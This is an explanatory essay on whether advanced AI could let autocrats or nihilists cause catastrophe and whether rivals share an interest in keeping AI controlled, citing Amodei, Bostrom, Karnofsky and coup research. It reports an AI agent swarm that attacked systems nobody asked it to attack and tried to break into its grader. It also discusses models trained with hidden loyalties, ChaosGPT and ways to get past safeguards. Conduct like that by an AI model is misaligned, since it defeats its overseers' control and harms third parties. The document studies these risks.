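# Advanced AI in the hands of autocrats and nihilists, and the shared interest in keeping AI under control

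## The two claims and what each would need to be true

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) today mostly means general-purpose models, which are computer systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and other data and can then write, program, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the strongest models. As the models have improved, researchers, company heads and governments have argued over two claims about the danger they pose.

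The first claim is that advanced AI could let rulers, or people bent on destruction, cause catastrophic harm. The second is that almost everyone, including rival governments, loses if AI escapes human control, so rivals have a reason to cooperate. Catastrophic harm means death or loss of freedom for a large part of humanity, or damage from which societies could not recover. A terrorist attack that kills hundreds falls far short of this, as does a stolen election in one small country.

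Someone can hold either claim without the other. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, doubts that AI will wipe out humanity but worries about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. Someone can also hold both, since a government that wants to keep AI under control may also want to use it to do harm.

### The strongest versions

Malicious use means a person, group or government deliberately using AI to cause harm. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) treats it as the central problem with artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. (The US government now uses "superintelligence" for all AI.) Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the power ASI would confer, along with the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, and that whether its makers lose control of it is secondary.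 If he is right, perfectly obedient AI would still be dangerous, because people could order it to do harm. He also thinks that much work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

Two sorts of people matter most for this claim. A nihilist, or omnicidal actor, wants to kill as many people as possible, or everyone, as an end in itself or to fulfil a belief. Nihilists have always lacked the skill to kill on that scale, and AI might supply it. An autocrat rules, or is trying to rule, without limits from elections, courts or other institutions. Repression takes a great many people, some of whom refuse to take part, and AI might replace them.

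The second claim is strongest if one accepts the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue goals, very likely to pursue the wrong ones, and lethally dangerous if it does. MIRI expects human extinction if such an AI is built with anything like current methods. It would then make no difference whether an American or a Chinese laboratory built it first, because people in both countries would die. But the case for cooperation requires only that the damage would be severe, would cross borders and would be more than either side could contain.

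### Three dangers, and who shares an interest in preventing them

The most widely backed survey of the field is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers to it. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks (to jobs and to human autonomy). This division helps separate intended from unintended harm, but it is less useful for studying autocrats, because no chapter deals specifically with governments that turn AI on their own citizens. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers censorship and mass surveillance, but groups them with bioterrorism under malicious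 use, although a state and a lone killer have very different interests.

Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, treats the two claims separately in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and act ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would have to ask what this new country wants. Even if it simply follows instructions, terrorists might hire some of its people as mercenaries. A dictator or a company might also own the whole country and use it to dominate everyone else.

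These correspond to uncontrolled AI (a system that people have lost control of, whoever built it), destruction by individuals or small groups, and deliberate use by rulers. The table shows how the interests differ across the three cases.

| Danger | Two rival governments | An autocrat | A nihilist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few people use AI for mass killing | Both want to prevent it | Wants to prevent it | Wants it |
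| A ruler uses AI to seize or keep power | Each fears it in the other; neither readily limits itself | Wants it at home, fears it in a rival | Has no clear stake |
| AI that no one controls | Both lose, unless one thinks it can contain the damage | Loses, because a ruler needs AI that obeys | May welcome it, or set it loose |

The top row offers some hope of cooperation. Amodei doubts most kinds of international cooperation on AI but makes a possible exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. The middle row offers no such common ground, because an autocrat can sincerely support every measure that keeps AI obedient and then order it to find dissidents. The "almost" in "almost everyone loses" is there because of the nihilist. Hendrycks and colleagues count the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use, so a person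 with the right motive could turn the first danger into the third.

The rows also support different policies, since fear of an autocrat's AI is a reason to get ahead of the autocrat and fear of uncontrolled AI is a reason to slow down together. Anthropic holds both positions. Its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead, and names the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule. (Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and supplies US defence agencies, so the argument suits its business, though Amodei also lists AI companies among the possible culprits.) Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, sees a contradiction here, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI that is powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant.

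### What AI can do in December 2026

Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, found that AI agents, which act on a computer with little supervision, could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Leading systems had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. Both results are now well out of date. Models work on unsolved problems in mathematics and write much of the code at the companies that make them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates a drastic acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026 and attributes it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Agents also find and exploit flaws in real software, according to a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July. Liu Shengyu, a researcher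 at the Chinese company DeepSeek quoted in Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), writes specialised low-level code called kernels and expects AI to match that work within six months to a year.

### The steps of the misuse claim

For a nihilist to cause a catastrophe with AI, five things have to happen in order.

1. Motive. Somebody must want mass death, which is rarer than wanting money or revenge. The objection that Amodei finds best belongs here. Biological weapons may not appeal to most violent people: they can infect the attacker, they are hard to aim, and making one takes months of patience. He still calls this flimsy protection, since the motive "only has to materialize once".
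2. Access. That person must get hold of a model that will help. Companies can refuse, monitor and cut off users of their own services. They cannot do so with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall such a model and that its safeguards are easier to remove.
3. Capability. The model must provide uplift, meaning that the person does better with it than with the tools already available, such as internet search. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule something out is weaker than finding it, and controlled trials exist to close that gap.
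4. Execution. Somebody has to obtain materials, do the physical work and release the result. Amodei's worry is less about facts than about coaching: a model that helps an average person through each failure over weeks or months, much as technical support does with a broken computer. How far material obstacles still hold people back remains difficult to assess, according to Bengio and colleagues.
5. Failure of defences. The authorities must miss the plot, or the response must come too late. Amodei cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where defenders might keep pace with attackers if they invest.

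The main reason to doubt the claim is that a defender needs to break only one of these links. But there could be many attempts, which is the main reason for concern. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, it takes only one of them to cause a disaster. So the claim can be true even if almost every would-be killer fails.

The same steps apply to an autocrat, but different ones are uncertain. Motive and access are hardly in doubt. Governments can build models, buy them or, as Amodei notes of undemocratic countries with large data centres, seize the machines that run them. Capability means that AI can do the work of informers, censors and soldiers. Execution means putting it in place before those people object, and the claim assumes that such objections restrain tyranny. Current autocracies need humans to carry out orders, and Amodei argues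 that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. If fear, money and ideology already overcome those limits in most cases, AI changes less than he supposes.

The defences against a ruler are courts, elections, mutinous armies and foreign powers. Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter an AI-armed conqueror, because AI might help to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to retaliate. Even a stable balance between great powers would not protect their own populations, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. A ruler can therefore meet the definition of catastrophe without conquering the world, if the state is large enough or nobody can ever remove the regime.

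### The steps of the shared-interest claim

The second claim has four steps. The first is that loss of control can happen, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Amodei rejects arguments like MIRI's as too theoretical because they assume that an AI will pursue one narrow goal with perfect consistency. He argues more modestly that training produces strange, unplanned behaviour, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that more capable systems will do more damage with it.

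In his September essay, Amodei also cites what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate to act against their instructions, but poor evidence that people could not have stopped them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally wayward but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

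The harm must also fall on every party. Extinction clearly would. A hijacked internet would hurt some countries more than others because they depend on it more, and a government might hope that its rival would suffer most. Hendrycks and colleagues describe unsafe racing as "in no one's best interest", but they also discuss why actors may risk extinction to avoid their own defeat. A leader who expects to lose everything to an enemy may accept that risk, so a harm common to all sides doesn't necessarily give them the same priorities.

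Leaders must also believe in the danger, and there are recent signs that some do. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". Days earlier *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had published an article warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies expect AI to reach human level but do not yet take superintelligence seriously. That would matter a good deal, because the strongest case for a shared interest is about superintelligence.

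The last step is trust or, failing that, verification, which means checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement. Believing in the danger does not create trust. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, describes AI developers as people fixated on destroying themselves, but he keeps working because other companies would go ahead without him. He also does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide the most advanced AI openly and cheaply to everyone. How much verification rivals need depends on whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would gain from joint restraint, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they need enforcement as well as reassurance. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and defects only from fear that the other won't be, so reassurance can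 be enough.

*Pacing the Frontier* argues that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. Amodei's proposal begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access. Its last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible".

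The misuse claim therefore requires only one person or regime to get through all the steps, while the shared-interest claim can lead to actual restraint only if every developer near the frontier gets through them, because a single developer outside an agreement can set the pace for the rest.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on AI risks uneven. It is robust for harms such as those from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They say governments may entrench useless measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof.

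Theory can establish what follows from a set of assumptions and which assumption matters most to the conclusion, but not how often the assumptions hold. History is the best source on motive and execution because it records who has attempted mass killing and where they failed, though nearly all of them worked without AI. Controlled trials isolate uplift by giving some novices a model and others only the internet. Because the volunteers don't intend to kill anyone and the tasks are harmless stand-ins, a trial cannot measure the chance of an attack. Reports of real misuse involve real motives, but they cover only the people whom companies or police noticed and may miss someone running an open-weight model on a private machine.

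For the shared-interest claim, researchers can use experiments and simulation games to change the incentives and see whether people race, but the students or officials playing the roles are not risking a real country. Surveys and forecasts record what people believe, which is one of the four steps, but are weak evidence of whether loss of control will occur. Arms control history can show that enemies have verified agreements about missiles and warheads. Past treaties do not settle the separate technical question of whether inspectors could do the same for software that anyone can copy.

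## Theory: why a few people bent on destruction might be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. No one has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

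Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one. But the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known how hard it would be to make a bomb when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy with common household materials. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but other scientists would have rediscovered the method. If governments had tried to confiscate the materials, they would probably have done so only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity under constant police surveillance.

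Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States also have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

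Bostrom argues that the easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation, and vice versa. He imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could make one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

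Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is hard to test because it covers everything anyone might ever invent, so no number of harmless inventions could refute it. The hypothesis is not specific to AI, but AI could matter in two ways. AI might speed up research and invention, and 80,000 Hours' *Catastrophic AI misuse* warns that the laws and norms that have limited weapons of mass destruction may not keep up. AI might also make existing weapons available to people who currently lack the skill to build them.

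### The overlap between motive and skill

Holden Karnofsky develops this second possibility in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Only a small share of people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and even fewer also want to use it. If an AI model could do the job of an expert adviser, anyone with access to it would have one, and many more of the people who want to carry out an attack would be able to.

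For an AI model to help a novice build a catastrophic weapon, there must be some such weapon that an expert can make on a modest budget and without especially rare materials. Karnofsky believes there is, but he notes that specialists dispute this for biological weapons. An expert must also be able to coach a novice remotely, through conversation, pictures and video, and a model must be able to take the expert's place. Finally, the novice must get past the model's safeguards, either by tricking the model or by getting hold of its files and removing the safeguards. In September 2024 Karnofsky thought that even the best models probably fell short of what this would take.

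The usual estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, is that 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus whose genome is public. Hendrycks and colleagues make the broader claim that the same number can "create new pathogens". Karnofsky adds that others might put the number lower. If 30,000 is right, about 1 person in 270,000 has the skill.

An example with invented numbers shows why the overlap between intent and skill matters. Suppose that 80 people in the world want to kill as many people as possible and that 1 person in 10,000 has the skill. If skill is as common among the 80 as among everyone else, the expected number of people with both is 80 × 1/10,000, or 0.008, and the chance that at least one such person exists is a little under 1%. If AI raises the share with the skill to 1 in 10, the expected number rises a thousandfold to 8, even though the number of people who want to kill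 is still 80.

Skilled attackers can still fail. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and N the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1−p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1−(1−p)^N.

| Number of attempts | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each | 5% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 34% |
| 80 | 7.7% | 55% | 98% |
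| 800 | 55% | over 99.9% | almost certain |

Karnofsky suggests that a model becomes dangerous when it gives a college-educated person without relevant expertise a chance of success above, for instance, 10%. If eight people each had a 10% chance, there would be a 57% chance that at least one succeeded.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if AI gives the skill to orders of magnitude more people, the risk rises by orders of magnitude too. The table shows that this is roughly right when the overall chance is small, but not when it is large. The argument also assumes that the newly skilled people are as likely to want mass death as those who already had the skill.

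Real attempts would not be independent, because many attackers might use the same model and fail because of the same mistake. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no novice can do the task, whatever AI they use, and that otherwise each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding. The average chance per attempt is still 5%, but 80 attempts now give a 50% chance of at least one success rather than 98%, because extra attempts are useless if the task is impossible. Doubt about whether AI can replace practical skill therefore matters more than the formula suggests.

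Bostrom expects that one attack would make the idea familiar everywhere, so more people would try to copy it. But the authorities would also be more alert, which would lower later attackers' chance of success. The formula is not a forecast, but it is a good reason not to be reassured by a small p alone.

### Who might want to end humanity

Bostrom argues that because people vary, any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, so a large enough population will contain people who do. His list of reasons includes ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity. Neither he nor Karnofsky counts the people with such a motive.

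Phil Torres, a philosopher who now publishes as Émile P. Torres, has sorted the people who might want to end humanity into four main kinds, based on their beliefs.

- Apocalyptic believers think that destroying the present world will bring about a better one, or fulfil a prophecy. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example.
- Misguided moralists think that ending humanity would be an act of mercy. Some versions of negative utilitarianism, the view that the only moral aim is to reduce suffering, seem to imply that a painless end to all life would be good. Nearly everyone who takes the view seriously rejects violence.
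- Ecological extremists want people gone for the sake of other species.
- Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances or hatreds, as many school shooters do, and would extend them to everyone if they could.

These people would pose different problems. An apocalyptic group may have money and followers, but any follower might reveal its plans. A lone killer is harder to notice, and because he has less help, an AI adviser might make more difference to him. An ecological extremist would not want a weapon that also ruins the natural world.

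The typology is also narrower than Bostrom's residual. An extortionist who destroys a city with a homemade bomb belongs to the residual but does not want to end humanity. The number of people with the motive therefore depends on the weapon. Many more people might want to destroy one city than want to kill everyone, and we can't infer much about the size of one group from an estimate of the other.

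Hendrycks and colleagues also consider people who might deliberately release AI agents that nobody controls. Some would do it to cause harm, and others because they think AI deserves freedom or should succeed humanity. The paper quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who has said that "we should not resist succession" by AI. But people can expect AI to replace humanity, or even welcome it, without wanting to kill anyone. The paper also puts sociopaths and psychopaths at around 3% of the population, which would be about 250 million people worldwide. Almost none of them attempt mass murder, so the figure is little help in estimating how many would use such a weapon.

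A month after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project called ChaosGPT turned the model into an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. The agent collected information about nuclear weapons and posted messages on Twitter, but it was far too weak to do harm. The episode is decent evidence that someone will give an AI such instructions, if only as a stunt.

### Whether the motivated can become competent

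There may be few people with both the skill and the desire to kill large numbers of people, for reasons that AI would not change. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim thinks people should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. Part of his answer is that most people don't want to commit it because "they're busy". A person who spends ten years training as a biologist usually acquires colleagues, a career and something to lose. Someone who wants to kill everyone may also lack the patience or self-control for a long project.

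This supports Karnofsky's argument if the missing ingredient is training, which the AI would replace, but the argument is weaker if the ingredient is character. In the invented example, 1 person in 10 has the skill once AI is available. If only 1 in 1,000 of the 80 people with the motive has it, the expected number with both is 0.08 instead of 8. Amodei would reply that a model can coach someone through repeated failures, which would make up for some lack of persistence. It is not obvious that coaching would make up for paranoia or an inability to keep a secret.

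Controlled trials cannot settle this, because their volunteers are ordinary novices. If AI helps trained biologists more than it helps beginners, the overlap would also grow much less than the example implies, because few of the 80 would have the training.

Materials are another obstacle. Bostrom's own example is nuclear weapons, which have remained in the hands of states because the ingredients are hard to make, however much people know about physics. Karnofsky concedes that sufficient restrictions on materials and technologies, including made-to-order DNA, could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Bostrom likewise suggests that a few closely monitored companies should supply DNA as a service, so that customers do not own the machines that make it.

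But such restrictions have to keep working as the technology spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the price of gene synthesis has halved about every 15 months, and that benchtop machines could let people avoid companies' screening. Cheaper equipment does not make anyone good at laboratory work, though, and only experiments can show how much a novice can learn about practical work from a model.

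The Carnegie Endowment (2024) published a warning that rigorous, quantified answers may not be available until AI systems that clearly pose the danger exist. This is a fair reason to prepare early rather than wait for better evidence before doing anything expensive, but it does not make the danger more likely.

### Offence and defence

AI would also help people trying to prevent attacks. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses fraud as an example. If criminals began using AI for large-scale fraud, the first cases might lead banks to spend more on detecting it with the same sort of AI before the losses became very large.

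Computer security could go the same way, since developers can use a model to find and repair flaws in their software before anyone attacks, and a damaging attack requires more than a flaw. Karnofsky was more worried about the short run, in which attackers might find serious flaws faster than developers could repair them. When he wrote, the damage from major cyberattacks appeared to be falling over time, but AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software, so the past trend is a poor guide. NotPetya, a malicious program that spread in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Karnofsky thought tens of billions of dollars a year was plausible if major cyberattacks became common, but even that would be far less serious than the death of a large part of humanity.

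Defence is harder in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the attacker has the advantage because a pathogen can spread around the world from a single release before anyone mounts an effective defence. They note that half of Europeans and a quarter of Americans caught the omicron variant of COVID-19 within 100 days of its detection. A software company can send out a fix within hours, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. AI may make vaccine design much faster, but the later stages are slower to change.

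Hendrycks and colleagues mention defences that do not depend on recognising a new disease quickly, such as better protective equipment and far-range ultraviolet light, as well as wastewater monitoring to catch outbreaks early. Governments would have to pay for most of this before an attack, when the need seems least urgent. So the claim that AI favours defence in the long run may be true but of little help if one attack in the meantime is enough.

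Rules about who may use AI can also favour attackers. Karnofsky argues that if companies forbid using AI for political persuasion, only rule-breakers benefit, and that it might be safer to let everyone use the tools. In politics, each side can at least answer the other. The argument does not apply to biological weapons, because giving a thousand law-abiding biologists access to a model does not offset the harm done by one person who releases a pathogen. Their access helps only if they use it to develop defences that work in time.

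### Killing many and killing everyone

Most of the arguments above concern attacks that kill many people, and killing everyone would be much harder. Karnofsky cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths, or less than 0.2% of the world's population, and that the 1918 influenza killed about 2%, by some estimates. Even that is far below Bostrom's threshold of 15%, which is itself far below extinction. As a disease kills more people, the survivors are likely to avoid each other, and some communities are already remote.

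One reason is that engineered diseases could be worse than natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say that designers could make them deadlier or easier to transmit, and that the Black Death, which they estimate killed 200 million people, would be equivalent to four billion deaths today. But medieval Europeans didn't know what caused the plague, so the comparison is better evidence of how vulnerable people have been than of what a novice with an AI adviser could achieve. Bostrom's thought experiment assumes a disease that kills billions from one release, but he offers no evidence that anyone could make it.

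A catastrophe does not require extinction. Several attacks could add up to one, as in the story of the easy nuclear bomb, where hundreds of people destroy one city each. But not all writers mean the same thing by "catastrophe". Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion. His argument could be right about attacks of that size without settling whether a nihilist could kill a large part of humanity.

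Extinction seems easiest to imagine if an attacker releases uncontrolled AI, because he would not need to plan the destruction himself. But the AI would have to be able to survive and act despite everyone's efforts to stop it, and once such AI exists, people might lose control of it by accident anyway.

### Turning scenarios into estimates

The theory so far contains almost no measured quantities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to supply some. It starts from the observations that analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they have not imagined, and that people tend to assume the worst event in the past is the worst possible. One of its examples is Karnofsky's two barely overlapping populations.

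Carpenter and colleagues want an institution to run repeated exercises for AI, modelled on one that the US government already runs with insurers. Under the government's terrorism insurance programme, officials describe a fictional attack in detail and ask insurers to estimate the losses.

1. One team writes a specific story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
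3. The institution combines these answers with data on events that have really happened, publishes the result and commissions another story.

The model is a standard one from insurance, in which disasters arrive at random. If an event happens on average λ times a year and costs ξ each time, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who does not speculate has a probability π of considering the event, and so underestimates the loss by (1−π) × λ × ξ on average. With invented numbers again, an event that happens on average once in 500 years and costs $1 trillion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a one in four chance of considering it would underestimate the loss by an average of $1.5 billion a year.

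The most useful part of the proposal is that it separates the people who write the stories from the underwriters who estimate how likely the stories are. The writers may come to believe their own frightening stories, but underwriters who had no part in the writing can call a vivid story extremely unlikely. This safeguard fails if the underwriters are just as frightened. Carpenter and colleagues show that the underwriters' estimates could then lead a regulator to impose restrictions that the true risk does not justify.

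*Dark Speculation* offers a method but does not estimate the risk of an AI-assisted attack. Any estimates would be hard to check because the method is meant to price events that have never happened, and an underwriter's experience of hurricanes and fires may not help much. The basic model assumes that disasters occur independently, although *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that real attacks may cluster after somebody discovers a new way to attack. It also notes that malicious people could learn from the stories. Average annual loss is a suitable measure for an insurer who can recover from a bad year, but much less suitable for damage from which a society might never recover.

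### Remedies and their price

Bostrom sees four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police everyone far more effectively, or create effective global governance. He sees limited promise in the first two. Halting invention everywhere would be nearly impossible and extremely harmful, although slowing particular technologies may help. A general defence against technologies that let individuals cause mass destruction would require surveillance of everyone in the world in real time, and it might need to be in place before the technology exists.

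The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies with two more modest proposals. Researchers could map possible technologies in advance to identify the dangerous ones, and governments could shrink the apocalyptic residual through deradicalisation. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, deradicalisation that cut the number of attempts from eight to four would lower the chance of at least one success from 34% to 19%. But a single person whom the programme missed could still cause the disaster.

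Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments will overreact to the threat of terrorism. A state might introduce intense surveillance and keep powerful AI in the hands of a trusted few, who could then use both to make their rule permanent. The researchers would prefer a democratically accountable body to control the most dangerous systems, with no more monitoring than is necessary and none that could suppress dissent. That is a reasonable aim for a country with working courts and elections, but an autocrat could adopt the surveillance without the accountability.

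## Theory and data on autocrats: what AI changes for a ruler

Every ruler depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order, stall, leak information or change sides. In August 1991, when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow President Mikhail Gorbachev, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always stop a ruler. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the government imprisoned him and sent other commanders. But the chance of refusal still forces a ruler to keep many people content or afraid, and he can't be sure what they will do until he gives the order.

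AI that replaced these people could help someone who wants to seize power as well as someone who already has it.

### Three ways to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the first case. It argues that one person or a very small group could take over even an established democracy by using AI that is better than people at most work, including military planning, hacking and weapons design.

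The most open way to seize power with AI is to replace officials and soldiers with AI that answers to one person. Governments would have ordinary reasons to start, since AI is cheap and fast and their rivals would be using it too. Someone will have to decide what the AI does when the leader's orders conflict with the law. If it follows the leader, he can carry out an illegal order without persuading anyone. Human soldiers could still stop him until he had enough armed machines, but he might not need to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions.

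An AI can also have a hidden loyalty, behaving normally until it has a chance to help a particular person take power. Someone senior at an AI company could train this loyalty into a model, and an army that bought the model might not detect it in testing. If the model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

No public case comes close to this, but one crude episode shows how much a few insiders can change. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions, but *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) treats the episode as deliberate political realignment. Users noticed immediately because the answers were so strange, but a competent plotter would make the change less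 obvious.

Finally, a company head or senior official might keep the strongest systems to himself and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons until nobody could stop him. The danger depends on how long he could stay ahead. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), doubts that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subjugate the world, because modern communications would spread it. But a coup in one country might need a lead of only a few months, and AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen it.

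Davidson and colleagues want developers to train their models not to help with coups, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest systems among several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that no single model runs the army. These measures are sensible where courts and legislatures can still enforce them, but they offer much less to people already living under an autocrat, because he would choose the auditors.

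### Could a regime become permanent?

Caplan writes about totalitarian states, which try to control nearly all of life, rather than the more common authoritarian ones, which mainly want political obedience. He argues that succession has been the weak point of totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and were very secure even while their policies starved millions of people. Their regimes softened because later leaders were less committed to totalitarianism. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Gorbachev's reforms led to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

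On this view, better surveillance would catch more dissidents but would probably not make totalitarian rule last longer. A regime can already keep a country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who threaten it are secret sceptics within the ruling party, many of whom lose faith when they see how much better people live in freer countries. A regime could cut off contact with those countries, but its economy and army would then fall behind.

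This is a good objection to treating every new camera as a step towards permanent tyranny. But Caplan wrote mainly about brain scans, drugs, genetic screening and longer lifespans, and hardly considered AI. AI could read everything that party members write and look for signs of doubt. It could also do the work of senior officials, so the party would have fewer chances to promote a reformer by mistake.

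Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and to build institutions that would pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Values change from one human generation to the next, but a computer can copy a file exactly and correct errors in the copies. AI officials could therefore keep the founder's goals after his death, and the regime could check each new official against the stored original. If the regime were also too strong for any outsider to defeat, it is not obvious what would end it.

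The argument is about what would be feasible, not what is likely. It also requires somebody to give AI goals that it keeps and interprets as intended, even in unforeseen situations. If MIRI is right that current methods cannot do this, a ruler who tried to make his regime permanent would lose control of the AI instead. Progress in alignment would make that loss of control less likely and a permanent dictatorship more feasible.

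A regime would also have to dominate a large part of the world and then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, no totalitarian state has come close to doing this, but there is some chance that AI and other new technologies will soon make it possible.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, though he admits this is guesswork. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. With cheap genetic screening for personality, it would be 3% if parents controlled the technology and 10% if governments did. He evidently thinks that having other countries to compare with, or flee to, matters much more than any one invention.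 He also distrusts calls for countries to unite against global threats, because the unified government might be worse than the threat.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The data on real autocracies concern much weaker technology than advanced AI. The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), tests whether Chinese police buy facial recognition after unrest and whether it reduces unrest later. It matches nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and identifies about 28,000 contracts with police and other security agencies. To measure unrest, it uses 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events in news reports.

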